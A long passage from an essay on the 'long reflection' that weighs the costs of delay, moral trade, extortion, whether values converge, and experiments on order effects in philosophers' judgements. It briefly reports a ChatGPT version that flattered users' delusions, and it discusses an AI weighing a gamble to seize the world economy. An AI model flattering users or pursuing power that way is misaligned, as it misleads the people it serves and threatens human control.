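Ord says that Hanson is attacking a straw man, because neither Ord nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology until it was proved safe or the reflection was over. *The Precipice*, published a year before Hanson's post, supports Ord. It says that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold", compares the reflection to the Renaissance, and allows humanity to act before it has finished reflecting. It also rejects a single world state in favour of the fewest binding international constraints needed, in a passage that Hanson himself quoted.

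He had some excuse for reading the proposal more broadly. MacAskill's 2018 picture of 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years sounds like a world that has paused. Ord's examples of irreversible steps in the book also included genetic improvement of human biology, which many people might want for their children long before philosophers had finished debating it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, restate the problem in terms of economic growth. At 3 per cent a year, an economy grows more than 360-fold in 200 years, which transforms a society. A reflection meant to precede such changes would have to block even modest growth, and they consider blocking it illiberal. They question what would be new about a reflection that allowed growth, since liberal societies have been debating and revising their values for centuries. Ord's 2026 comment largely accepts that the reflection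 would resemble ordinary liberal life, but adds the removal of traps and a long delay for a few technologies.

So most of Hanson's argument about a static world does not apply to Ord's version, but the problem of enforcement remains. Hanson was willing to slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times", while Ord wants to limit some areas for thousands of years. Over that time computers would presumably get cheaper and knowledge would spread, so a ban on superintelligence would have to restrain more and more people. One commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* thought that societies could delay technologies that are expensive and bring no clear personal benefit, but not something like a treatment for ageing. Interstellar settlement looks like the first kind. Superintelligence is expensive too, but whoever builds it expects to profit. If the forecasts for 2027 are even roughly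 right, governments would also have to agree on a ban very soon.

### What a delay would cost

A delay has two drawbacks for the long-term future. Some of the universe's resources become unusable while humanity waits, and a catastrophe may happen before humanity acts.

Ord puts the upper limit on reflection at millions of years, after which humanity would start to lose appreciable fractions of the future, but he doesn't say what fraction is appreciable. If we pessimistically assume that waiting one million years loses 1 per cent of the future, each year loses one part in 100 million, and 10,000 years of reflection loses 0.01 per cent.

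The risk of catastrophe matters far more than lost resources. *The Time of Perils* (2025), a philosophy working paper, cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity goes extinct or its society collapses irreversibly this century. If the risk stayed constant, it would be about 1 in 550 each year and 84 per cent over 1,000 years, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be roughly one in 80 million. At that level, the expected loss from a year's risk is about 180,000 times the loss of resources from waiting a year. Ord's estimate includes dangers from new technology, some of which his delay would remove, so it overstates the risk in the world he has in mind. The estimate still explains why he wants security before reflection.

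The more reflection improves the future, the more risk is worth bearing for it. Let *r* be the yearly risk, *N* the number of years of reflection, *c* the share of the future lost per year, and *g* the factor by which reflection improves the future. Reflection is worthwhile if *g* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup> × (1 − *cN*) is greater than 1.

| Length of the wait | Share of the future lost by starting late | Highest acceptable yearly risk if the future becomes 10 per cent better | Highest acceptable yearly risk if it becomes twice as good |
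|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 145 |
| 1,000 years | 0.001% | 1 in 10,500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10,000 years | 0.01% | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 14,400 |
| 1 million years | 1% | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 1.5 million |

At today's yearly risk of 1 in 550, a century of reflection is worthwhile if it doubles the value of the future but not if it adds only a tenth. For a thousand years of reflection to be worthwhile, the yearly risk would have to be about 2.5 times lower than today's in the first case and 19 times lower in the second. The table assumes that acting at once would end the yearly risk, perhaps because people would soon live around many stars. If the danger continued anyway, waiting would add less risk. The calculation also leaves out the interests of people alive now, who might die of diseases that superintelligence could have cured.

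Wei Dai's position has a problem if security comes only near the end of the self-correction, because humanity would then be exposed to risk for most of a very long wait. He can answer that acting early would be worse, since deeply flawed people would be building superintelligence. The formula can account for this. If building superintelligence now carried a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and waiting removed that chance, waiting would make the future about 11 per cent better in expectation even if nobody's values improved.

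The yearly risk should also include Hanson's fear that the reflection would become permanent, because humanity would lose most of the future if a regime never let it act. If the chance of that happening were one in 1,000 each year, it would be 63 per cent over 1,000 years. If it were one in 10,000 each year, it would be just under 10 per cent over the same period, about as bad as the gamble on superintelligence that the delay was supposed to avoid.

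## Proposals to speed up part of the reflection and postpone irreversible choices

Ord wants people to reflect before anyone builds superintelligence, while Bentham's Bulldog would eventually let superintelligence do the reflecting and most of the deciding. Several writers, mostly at Forethought, have proposed a middle course in which AI does part of the work quickly and people postpone irreversible choices. A society could combine the four proposals below, although they sometimes interfere with each other.

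| Proposal | What AI speeds up | What stays slow | Who has to agree | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viatopia: reach a good position before choosing a goal | Science, economic growth, the search for arguments | The choice of a final goal | Anyone able to make an irreversible choice alone | One party acts early, or the interim arrangements contain a lasting mistake |
| Division of labour: AI handles facts, people handle values | Settling factual disputes, finding errors in reasoning | Changes in what people care about | Each person who relies on the answers | Biased advisers, or decisions that come before people are ready |
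| Moral trade: groups with different values make deals | Finding and enforcing deals | Each group's thinking about its own values | The groups that control the resources | Threats, concentrated power, bans on what a minority values |
| Limits on how hard anyone pursues one set of values | Anything within the limits | Steps beyond them | Anyone able to expand without limit | A group that refuses and outgrows the rest |

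### A good position before a final goal

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a halfway stage in which society is already heading towards a future close to the best one possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. MacAskill coined the word from the Latin for "by way of". People lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around even if they don't know where they should end up. The equivalent for a society might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but a viatopia need not last long if superintelligence does much of the thinking.

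The essay contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians design an ideal society and aim straight for it, but later generations have usually found their designs appalling. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this gives them no way to choose between, for example, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines viatopia more exactly. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed outcome at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society with a 50 per cent chance of such an outcome and a 50 per cent chance of extinction would therefore qualify, if extinction counts as zero. For people who reject numerical scales of value, the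 footnote instead gives the standard as a very high chance of a near-best outcome, which that society would not meet. Even the looser standard is far above the 5 to 10 per cent that MacAskill expects.

In a February 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill whether the idea of viatopia was vacuous. MacAskill replied that it was a framework for organising thought, and that it left open who should have power, how widely to spread it, and when and how to make the big decisions. People fight over these questions, so agreeing to aim for viatopia would settle rather little. MacAskill favours spreading power widely, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting. Some people who worry about extinction would rather concentrate power, since every additional powerful actor might build a catastrophic weapon.

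MacAskill uses the term *lock-out* for a binding decision that keeps other decisions open. His model is the US Constitutional Convention, where about forty people argued for three months and agreed on procedures that later generations could use and amend. But the constitution also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, which shows that postponing a decision can do great harm to people who needed it made sooner.

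### Facts from AI, values from people

Torges (2026) argues in *How long is the long reflection?* that people use "reflection" to mean two different things. *Learning* means forming more accurate beliefs where there is a fact of the matter, and AI can speed it up enormously. *Becoming* means changing what one values, and Torges thinks this happens at a human pace.

This suggests dividing the work between AI and people. If two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, AI could investigate the consequences and perhaps end the dispute. It could also point out what MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, call "transparent" errors, meaning mistakes in reasoning that people recognise once someone shows them. People would then work through the remaining disagreements about values at their own pace. Nobody knows how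 much disagreement would remain, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a lot.

The arrangement depends on people wanting advisers who correct them. *Convergence and Compromise* observes that politicians choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill recalls a version of ChatGPT that praised users for delusions, such as believing the FBI was talking to them through the television. He worries that subtler flattery could persist and reinforce people's political biases.

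An adviser that sticks to facts still has to decide which facts to mention. Someone choosing dinner gets different advice from an AI that brings up the suffering of chickens than from one that waits to be asked. So the adviser influences people's values even if it never expresses an opinion about those values.

The learning would also finish long before people had changed enough to accept its conclusions. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them this year. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The division of labour therefore helps most with decisions that can wait for people to catch up.

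### Dividing the galaxies

Groups that never come to share values could still make deals. In a *moral trade*, people exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved.

*Convergence and Compromise* applies this to space. In its example, most people have fairly common-sense moral views and think a flourishing Milky Way is about as good as the future can get. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who think every extra galaxy of happy lives makes the future better. The first group gets the Milky Way, and the second gets all the other galaxies within reach.

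For example, suppose 10,000 equal galaxies are within reach. Before the trade, the majority controls 99 per cent of each and the utilitarians 1 per cent.

| | Common-sense majority, share of its best outcome | Utilitarian minority, share of its best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 99% | 1% |
| After the trade | 100% | 99.99% |

The utilitarians give up their small part of the Milky Way and receive 9,999 galaxies that the majority hardly cares about. Both sides do so well because one galaxy can fully satisfy the majority's wishes, and the utilitarians don't mind which galaxies they get. Superintelligence could help by finding such deals and making contracts that neither side can break.

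The utilitarians might have to give up much more, though. They gain from any share above 1 per cent, so a majority with even a slight wish to own distant galaxies, perhaps as collector's items, could keep most of the galaxies. Very rich people may well develop such wishes once they have everything else they want.

Trade also works badly between groups whose values are *linear*, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. For example, two utilitarian groups with equal resources might disagree about which kind of happiness is best. Each can get half of what it wants by spending its own resources on the kind it prefers. A compromise is better for both only if some hybrid life is more than half as good as the best life on each view, which MacAskill thinks is usually unlikely. Groups with similar values may even gain less from trading with each other than with groups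 whose values are very different. Two religious groups that worship different gods can each make a better deal with an environmentalist than with one another.

Some deals need many parties. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a case where a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which no one else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Suppose the simulations are worth 1 to the owner, and each galaxy of happy civilisations is worth 0.01 to every person. If all of them choose simulations, each gets 1, and if all choose civilisations, each gets 10,000. But any single owner who switches to simulations gains 0.99, so the agreement needs some way to hold people to it.

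MacAskill pointed out to 80,000 Hours that people who expected such an agreement could alter their preferences so that they no longer cared about the shared good, and would then have no reason to join. This is a serious problem for combining trade with reflection, because the prospect of an agreement gives people a reason to tamper with their values before bargaining begins.

Waiting until everyone has finished reflecting also has a drawback. Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty about the future. For instance, two countries with even chances of coming out ahead might both promise to share the gains, but once one of them is ahead, it has little reason to sign.

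### Threats and extortion

Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her resources. If he agrees, she uses them for things he finds worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

A willingness to trade can encourage extortion. If animal lovers pay farmers to close factory farms, someone may open the worst farm imaginable just to be paid to close it. The animal lovers can't easily tell this person from a farmer who would have opened the farm anyway. MacAskill called extortion his biggest worry about a world of widely shared power and trade.

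Threats that people carry out could do enormous damage even if they are rare. Suppose a fraction *f* of all resources goes into carrying them out, and each unit spent this way does *w* times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. The value of the future, as a share of the maximum, is then (1 − *f*) − *wf*. If *w* is 1, threats must use half of all resources to cancel out everything good. If *w* is 99, they need only 1 per cent, or 100 of the 10,000 galaxies in the example above. Many moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and some kinds of suffering may take fewer resources to produce than any comparable good.

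Groups that are unwilling to make threats could also lose most of their resources to groups that are willing, even if no one carries out a threat. A legal system might prevent this, but *Convergence and Compromise* leaves open whether all the groups would accept one and whether it would last. Groups that expect to profit from extortion would have a reason to object.

### Limits on pursuing one set of values

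People with different theories of the good life agree on a lot today because health and wealth are useful under nearly all of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to break down as technology lets people pursue more exact goals. Under *hedonism*, pleasant experience makes a life good, while under *preference-satisfaction* theories, getting what one wants does. Better health is useful under both. But a life designed for maximum pleasure might be unbroken bliss with hardly any wishes left, which could make it nearly worthless under a preference-satisfaction theory. More of today's agreement survives if nobody takes a theory to that extreme.

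The political philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a limit of this kind in his "meta-utopia", which Forethought lists as a possible viatopia. In it, many communities pursue their own visions of a good society, and people can leave at any time, but no community may force its vision on another. The right to leave would not help digital minds designed to enjoy servitude, because they would not want to use it.

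MacAskill's "saturation view" is a theory of value in which, according to Wiblin's summary, diversity is valuable in its own right and further copies of the same type of life add less and less value. If each copy added half as much as the one before, for example, the total value of any number of copies would be less than twice that of the first. Someone who accepted this view would not want to fill the universe with copies of the single best life, but it would not restrain people who reject it.

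Developers could also try to make AI systems risk-averse about resources, so that they prefer a modest guaranteed amount to a gamble on a huge one. MacAskill, who proposes this, gives the example of an AI with an even chance of seizing a world economy worth $1 quadrillion. If its values are linear in wealth, it will accept no less than $500 trillion to give up the attempt. Under the form of risk aversion he favours, with a utility of 1 − *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>, where *x* is the AI's wealth in billions of dollars, about $700 million would be enough. He acknowledges the argument that AI systems' goals may change as they learn, and that those with linear values could gain power over time.

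The same selection could act on human groups. *Viatopia and Buy-In* offers the hopeful view that most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have enough. That would make it much easier to agree on limits, but a few groups that always want more could still take whatever the others leave unused.

Strict limits would also conflict with moral trade. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider the best goods money can buy. If a majority banned utilitarians' favourite way of using distant galaxies, utilitarians would gain much less from owning those galaxies.

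### Whether a partial pause would hold

MacAskill's main example of a lock-out is the ban on settling other star systems, which he would keep in place until 2100. He thinks it reasonably likely that those who leave later could never catch up with those who leave first. If so, every party has a reason to leave a little before the ban ends.

Whether waiting is stable depends on how much a power gains by going first. Suppose two powers each get 90 if both wait and 40 if both go. If only one goes, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. A power then does better by waiting if it is more than 60 per cent confident that the other will wait too. But if going alone is worth 95, each power does better by going, whatever the other does.

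Moral trade could make waiting more attractive by promising each side nearly everything it wants. The technologist Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretopia" similarly relies on the hope that most people will care much more about getting some share of AI-driven abundance than about getting a larger one. Inspections and penalties could discourage going first. They matter most for a power with linear values, which always wants more galaxies, because it may have little to gain from trade.

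A pause on AI development has a further weakness, which MacAskill described to 80,000 Hours. If companies stopped training more capable models now, the laggards would catch up with the leaders, and everyone could keep stockpiling chips. Anyone who then broke the pause would have more computing power for automated AI research, so progress could be even faster than before. He prefers to slow down when AI starts to automate AI research, because AI can then help with safety and more governments will take the danger seriously. If METR's late-2026 estimates are roughly right, that point may already have arrived. He also thinks governments could verify limits on computing power more easily than limits on training.

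Avi Parrack of Forethought argued in October 2026 that the United States has room to slow down, because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a lead of a few months. This makes American restraint more plausible, but China might be less willing to join a pause that preserved such a large gap.

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai asks how long any AI pause should last and what it is for. The proposed ban on space settlement has an end date and a purpose, but if people have not decided how to govern space by 2100, they will face the same race to settle it, with more capable rockets.

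## Whether reflection converges or depends on its path

Advocates of compression want a fast process to reach the conclusions that people would otherwise reach slowly. This goal is clear only if slow reflection would always lead to the same conclusions, because otherwise the fast process has no single set of conclusions to match.

Suppose humanity could run a 10,000-year reflection a hundred times, with only small accidents differing between runs, and 60 runs ended with moral view A and 40 with view B. A fast process that always gives A has the best chance of matching any one slow run, but it removes B's 40 per cent chance. A fast process that gives A and B with the same odds as slow reflection will disagree with a given slow run 48 per cent of the time. Under a looser standard, any answer that slow reflection could have reached would be acceptable, but that includes both A and B, so someone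 would still have to choose between them.

Path dependence also weakens the case for slow reflection. Humanity would get only one of the hundred runs, and its result would depend a good deal on luck. Defenders of slow reflection would need some other reason to prefer it, such as that it is safer or that people would accept its result more willingly.

### Reasons to expect agreement

AI could clear up much of the moral disagreement that comes from factual disputes and errors in reasoning. If there are also moral truths, good reasoners should get closer to them as they learn more, wherever they start. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to flight, where a rare outcome was reached because something steered towards it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft and very few genomes produce working wings, but engineers built aircraft and evolution produced wings more than once.

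Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* requires more than agreement. Most people with power would have to reach the correct moral view and also want to act on it. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would keep doing it even after learning that something else was better, further reflection won't affect what she does. Reflection changes what people do only if they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be.

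They also doubt that present agreement is good evidence of where reflection leads. Some agreement comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People may also stop agreeing on widely useful goods such as health once they can pursue more specific goals.

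MacAskill and Moorhouse's third reason is that people have done very little reflecting so far. They picture moral reflection as a partly random walk. Two people who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever directions they took, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to make people's views diverge further, because some people will remain human while others enhance or upload themselves, and because people will take advice from differently trained AI systems.

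### Random steps, with and without a pull

In a toy model of the disagreement, a moral view is a point on a plane, and each round of reflection moves it a distance of 1 in a random direction. If two parties start at the same point and move independently, the average squared distance between them grows by 2 each round. Their typical distance after *n* rounds is therefore the square root of 2*n*, which is about 14 after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000.

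Now suppose that before each step both parties move 10 per cent of the way towards a shared point. This multiplies the squared distance between them by 0.81, and the two new steps then add 2. The distance *D* stops growing when *D*² = 0.81*D*² + 2, which gives a *D* of about 3.2, reached within about 20 steps. The starting points hardly matter, since the pull shrinks an initial gap of 100 to about half a unit in 50 steps.

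| What draws the parties | Typical distance after 100 steps | Typical distance after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 141 |
| A shared point, 1 per cent per step | 9 | 10 |
| A shared point, 10 per cent per step | 3 | 3 |
| Two separate points 50 apart, 10 per cent per step | 50 | 50 |
| Each other, 5 per cent of the gap per step | 3 | 3 |

Speed doesn't change these figures. If a step takes one year at human speed, 10,000 steps take ten years at a speed-up factor of 1,000, and the parties end up as far apart as they would after 10,000 years at human speed. But faster thinkers take more steps in a fixed period. Without a pull, the parties are about 4.5 apart after ten years of reflection at human speed, and about 141 apart after ten years at a factor of 1,000.

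The dispute is therefore about whether a shared pull exists, and experience so far may not settle it. After ten steps, two parties with a 1 per cent pull are typically 4.3 apart, compared with 4.5 if there is no pull. If humanity is still at an early stage of reflection, its record of moral disagreement is compatible with a weak shared pull or with none.

The last two rows of the table show that agreement can be misleading. When each party is drawn to its own point, someone who reruns their own reflection will keep getting nearly the same answer and may conclude that reflection converges, although they are getting no closer to the other party. When the parties are drawn only to each other, as people who want to conform are, they stay close together while their shared position wanders, and after 10,000 steps it is typically about 71 units from where they began. Their agreement is therefore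 no sign that they have found anything, and agreement among AI systems calls for the same caution.

Reflection could also converge on the wrong views. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention ideas so infectious that anyone who considers them is likely to adopt them and then stop looking for alternatives.

### If there are moral truths

If moral realism is true, reasoners could converge on the moral truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two ways this could happen. The arguments for the correct view might be stronger than those for any other, or the value of an experience might be part of its nature, so that anyone who has a good experience is inclined to believe it is good. Either mechanism should work on aliens and AIs as well as humans.

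Even so, people might agree about the moral truth without acting on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the correct view to strike most people as very weird, because nothing guarantees that it resembles what they already want. Philosophers disagree about whether believing it would motivate people to act. *Internalists* hold that moral belief motivates by its nature, so anyone who comes to believe that stealing is wrong becomes at least somewhat more averse to it. If so, people may avoid learning moral truths that would require large sacrifices, much as they avoid lectures about their duty to give to charity. *Externalists* hold that a person can believe that stealing is wrong and not care, so a whole society could agree about what is right and do something else.

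MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a partner a birthday present. Few people would cancel the present because they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would no longer see any justification for putting their partner's interests ahead of a stranger's.

Greater wealth might close some of this gap. People run out of things to buy for themselves sooner than they run out of ways to do good, so someone with even a weak wish to do good could spend most of a very large fortune on it. But by MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, today's billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year. That is about 6 per cent of the $800 billion a year that their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5 per cent real return. Altruists may also save more than other people and so come to own a growing share of the world's wealth. But patient savers can have mistaken values,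 and the most important decisions may come before their savings have grown.

The argument about motivation depends heavily on how far the moral truth is from common-sense morality. If the two turned out to be close, most people could live by the truth without much effort, and agreement in belief would do much to produce agreement in behaviour. Nobody can tell in advance how close they will be, so a realist can expect beliefs to converge and still be unsure whether behaviour would follow.

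### If there are none

Under antirealism, what is good for people to pursue depends on their own attitudes. This makes motivation less of a problem but agreement harder, because people's attitudes differ. On the simplest version, *subjectivism*, one outcome is better for you than another if you prefer it. People's preferences conflict, if only because each person gives special weight to their own survival. On a more refined version, one outcome is better for you than another if you would prefer it after some ideal process of reflection. People could then agree if their ideal processes all led to the same preferences.

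MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is unlikely because ethics has many *free parameters*, questions that facts and logic leave open. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians and want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is and which experiences are best, including experiences that no human brain can have. If there is no objective fact about how good an experience is, they need not give the same answers. Non-utilitarians also have to settle questions such as what matters besides welfare and how much of one good is worth giving up for another.

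Small chances of disagreement add up. If reflection leaves 20 independent yes-or-no questions open and two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, their chance of agreeing on all 20 is 12 per cent. If the chance on each is 50 per cent, their chance of agreeing on all 20 is about one in a million.

The process of reflection leaves some choices open. People have to decide whether and how to resolve contradictions in their values, how much weight to give intuitions about particular cases compared with simple general principles, and how far from their present values they are willing to move. People who make these choices differently may end up with different values without making any mistake.

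How much convergence matters depends on another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's premises, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If that is true, two people who differ slightly about which experiences are best may each think the other's ideal future would lose most of that value. Someone who would be happy with many kinds of flourishing society needs much less agreement, and shared human preferences might provide enough of it.

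Given the premise, MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should take less comfort from the common idea that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Human nature is too vague to settle such fine details. If anything can settle them, it will probably be something about the world that affects other reasoners too. So they think it more likely that either hardly anyone converges or many kinds of beings do.

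MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend acting mostly as though convergence is broad. If nobody converges, the obvious selfish strategy is to seek power. In their example, a person with a billionth of the world's power who increases it a hundredfold gains about a millionth of the value that the future would have if that person controlled everything. If convergence is broad, and a surviving humanity can expect a tenth of the best possible value, the same person achieves as much by raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000. They think a dedicated person can do better than that. This argument is a reason to act on the hope of convergence, but it isn't evidence for convergence. They consider it unlikely that most people would both reach the correct view and act on it, and they put more hope in moral trade.

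### Which idealised self?

*Convergence and Compromise* refers to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith when discussing people's reluctance to follow their idealised selves. His essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it.

The view is attractive because it explains how people can be wrong about their own values even if there are no independent moral truths. Some of these mistakes are factual, like Fred's guess about the box in Yudkowsky's example. In a harder example from Carlsmith, Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two choices. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and learning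 more facts about suits and children may not be enough to decide which.

Carlsmith's first worry is that the ideal is *indeterminate*. He imagines giving himself full information, which turns him into "galaxy Joe", a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He can't explain its appeal, though he says it is a little like happiness. He also says it would be a dreadful mistake for the ordinary Joe to create a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that a human brain cannot grasp, or he may have become an alien whose values no longer have anything to do with Joe's. On this theory, no further fact settles which is true. There might also be many galaxy Joes with different values, depending on what each of them learned first.

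Carlsmith also describes a novel that turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist would call the novel brainwashing before reading it and an insight afterwards. Choosing whether the ideal reflection process includes the novel therefore determines whether that person ends up an altruist or an egoist.

The second worry is *circularity*. If people choose their own ideal process, their present opinions about it may conflict or be mistaken, and some people would choose a process that protected their false beliefs. If we instead ask what process they would choose if they were idealised, we first need to know what idealising them involves. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Requiring that people endorse the process after going through it doesn't help much, because people can come out of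 brainwashing grateful for it.

His third worry is *passivity*. People who treat their ideal selves as the authority are always waiting for someone else's verdict. But the ideal self also has to decide what to value, and can't do so by asking what an ideal self would decide. Someone eventually has to make a choice that doesn't conform to any earlier standard. Carlsmith therefore thinks of idealised selves as advisers whom people may choose to follow. He thinks even selves that disagree about a great deal can rule some things out, since none of his plausible idealised selves would devote all their resources to eating bricks.

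Anyone who builds a fast reflection process has to decide what goes into it, in what order, and when it stops, and these decisions may determine the result. Someone with firm convictions could lose something they care about by deferring to a process that ends somewhere arbitrary. Assuming that reflection converges would be harmless if, without convergence, no result were better than another. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that this is true only for people whose values are still unformed.

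David Enoch asked in 2005 why subjectivists, who think that values depend on our attitudes, should idealise those attitudes at all. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) explains his argument using a watch. Checking the battery makes sense if you want to know the time, because the time doesn't depend on your watch. If the watch determined the time, any reading would be correct and the battery wouldn't matter. Enoch argues that, in the same way, it makes sense to improve our desires if they track independent values, but not if they create value. On his view, subjectivists can either stick with actual desires, which often leads to absurd results, or idealise them without a good reason.

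Sobel, who defends idealisation as a theory of what is good for a person, replies that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what an option would really be like. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Better information makes her desire respond to the real marriage, and a subjectivist can accept this as a reason for idealising. Sobel compares idealising to a careful ice-cream tasting, where the organisers can cleanse people's palates and vary the order of the flavours without taking a view on which flavour people ought to prefer.

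This seems a good answer to Enoch, though he maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But it offers little support for convergence, since careful tasters still like different flavours. It also justifies only part of what a reflection process does. Showing people accurately what their options would be like is good by Sobel's standard, but deciding how much simplicity should count against intuition needs some other defence.

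Sobel had earlier pointed out a problem with complete information. Nobody can learn from experience what each of many possible first kisses would be like, because only one of them can be the first. For some kinds of knowledge, then, a person will miss something whatever order they learn in.

### Order effects among moral philosophers

Experiments have shown that the order in which people consider moral questions can change their answers, even when they are professional philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. One pair, Switch and Push, came from the *trolley problem*. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a person into its path. Most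 people accept diverting the boxcar but reject pushing the person. However, people who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly, and are more likely to rate the two acts as equally good or bad. The effect was about as large in philosophers as in the other groups.

At the end, the participants said whether they accepted the *doctrine of double effect*, the view that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why Push is worse than Switch. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who had read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, but only 46 per cent of those who had read Push first. When the experimenters arranged two pairs of dilemmas so that both would shift opinion the same way, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. Among people with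 a doctorate in philosophy and competence in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. Some philosophers apparently chose a principle to fit judgements that the order of the questions had produced.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in which someone opens a trapdoor to drop a person into the boxcar's path. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others.

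| Group | Rated both acts the same when Switch came first | Rated both acts the same when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who saw Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants who saw Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, and extra reflection did not reduce the effect. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who said they knew the cases well or already had a stable opinion. It was larger among ethics specialists, but that may be due to chance, since there were only 99 of them.

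Wording also had a strong effect. Participants chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster that threatened hundreds of lives. Among philosophers who were told how many people would die under each option, 79 per cent chose the risky one, compared with 32 per cent of those who were given the same options but told how many would be saved.

One important result did not replicate in the second study, where the order of the cases had no detectable effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. Fifty-nine per cent endorsed it after reading Switch first, and 62 per cent after reading Switch second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the other questions in the study may have affected this result, but they describe their evidence about principles as equivocal.

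Later research supports the general finding about judgements of cases. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report that further work had confirmed the order effects in philosophers. Their own preregistered experiment tested five other biases, such as the effect of mentioning the swimmers an act would save rather than the fisherman it would kill. Together, the five manipulations influenced both moral philosophers and laypeople, with no significant difference between the groups. Philosophers may have been less affected by the saving or killing wording, but that difference might not survive a stricter statistical test. In *Moral Preference Reversals*, Sager et al. found across six studies with 719 participants that the ranking of two acts can reverse depending on whether people judge them separately or side by side.

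None of these experiments followed anyone for longer than it takes to fill in a questionnaire. They show that single judgements are easy to disturb, which in the toy model means that the steps are partly random, but they don't show whether there is a pull. A philosopher who leans one way on Monday and the other way on Friday may still have the same view as her colleagues after twenty years, because many small disturbances can cancel out. Path dependence requires early accidents to have lasting effects. The 2012 result about principles was the best evidence of this, since people carry a principle forward to new cases, but it failed to replicate.

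A fast process would have an advantage here because a computer could run the same reflection many times, changing the order of the cases and the wording of the arguments, whereas humanity can go through a long reflection only once. If the results agreed, order and wording would be much less of a worry, though the runs could still share a bias. If the results differed, people would learn that their conclusions depended on order or wording before they did anything irreversible.

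## Whether moral change comes from persuasion or generational replacement

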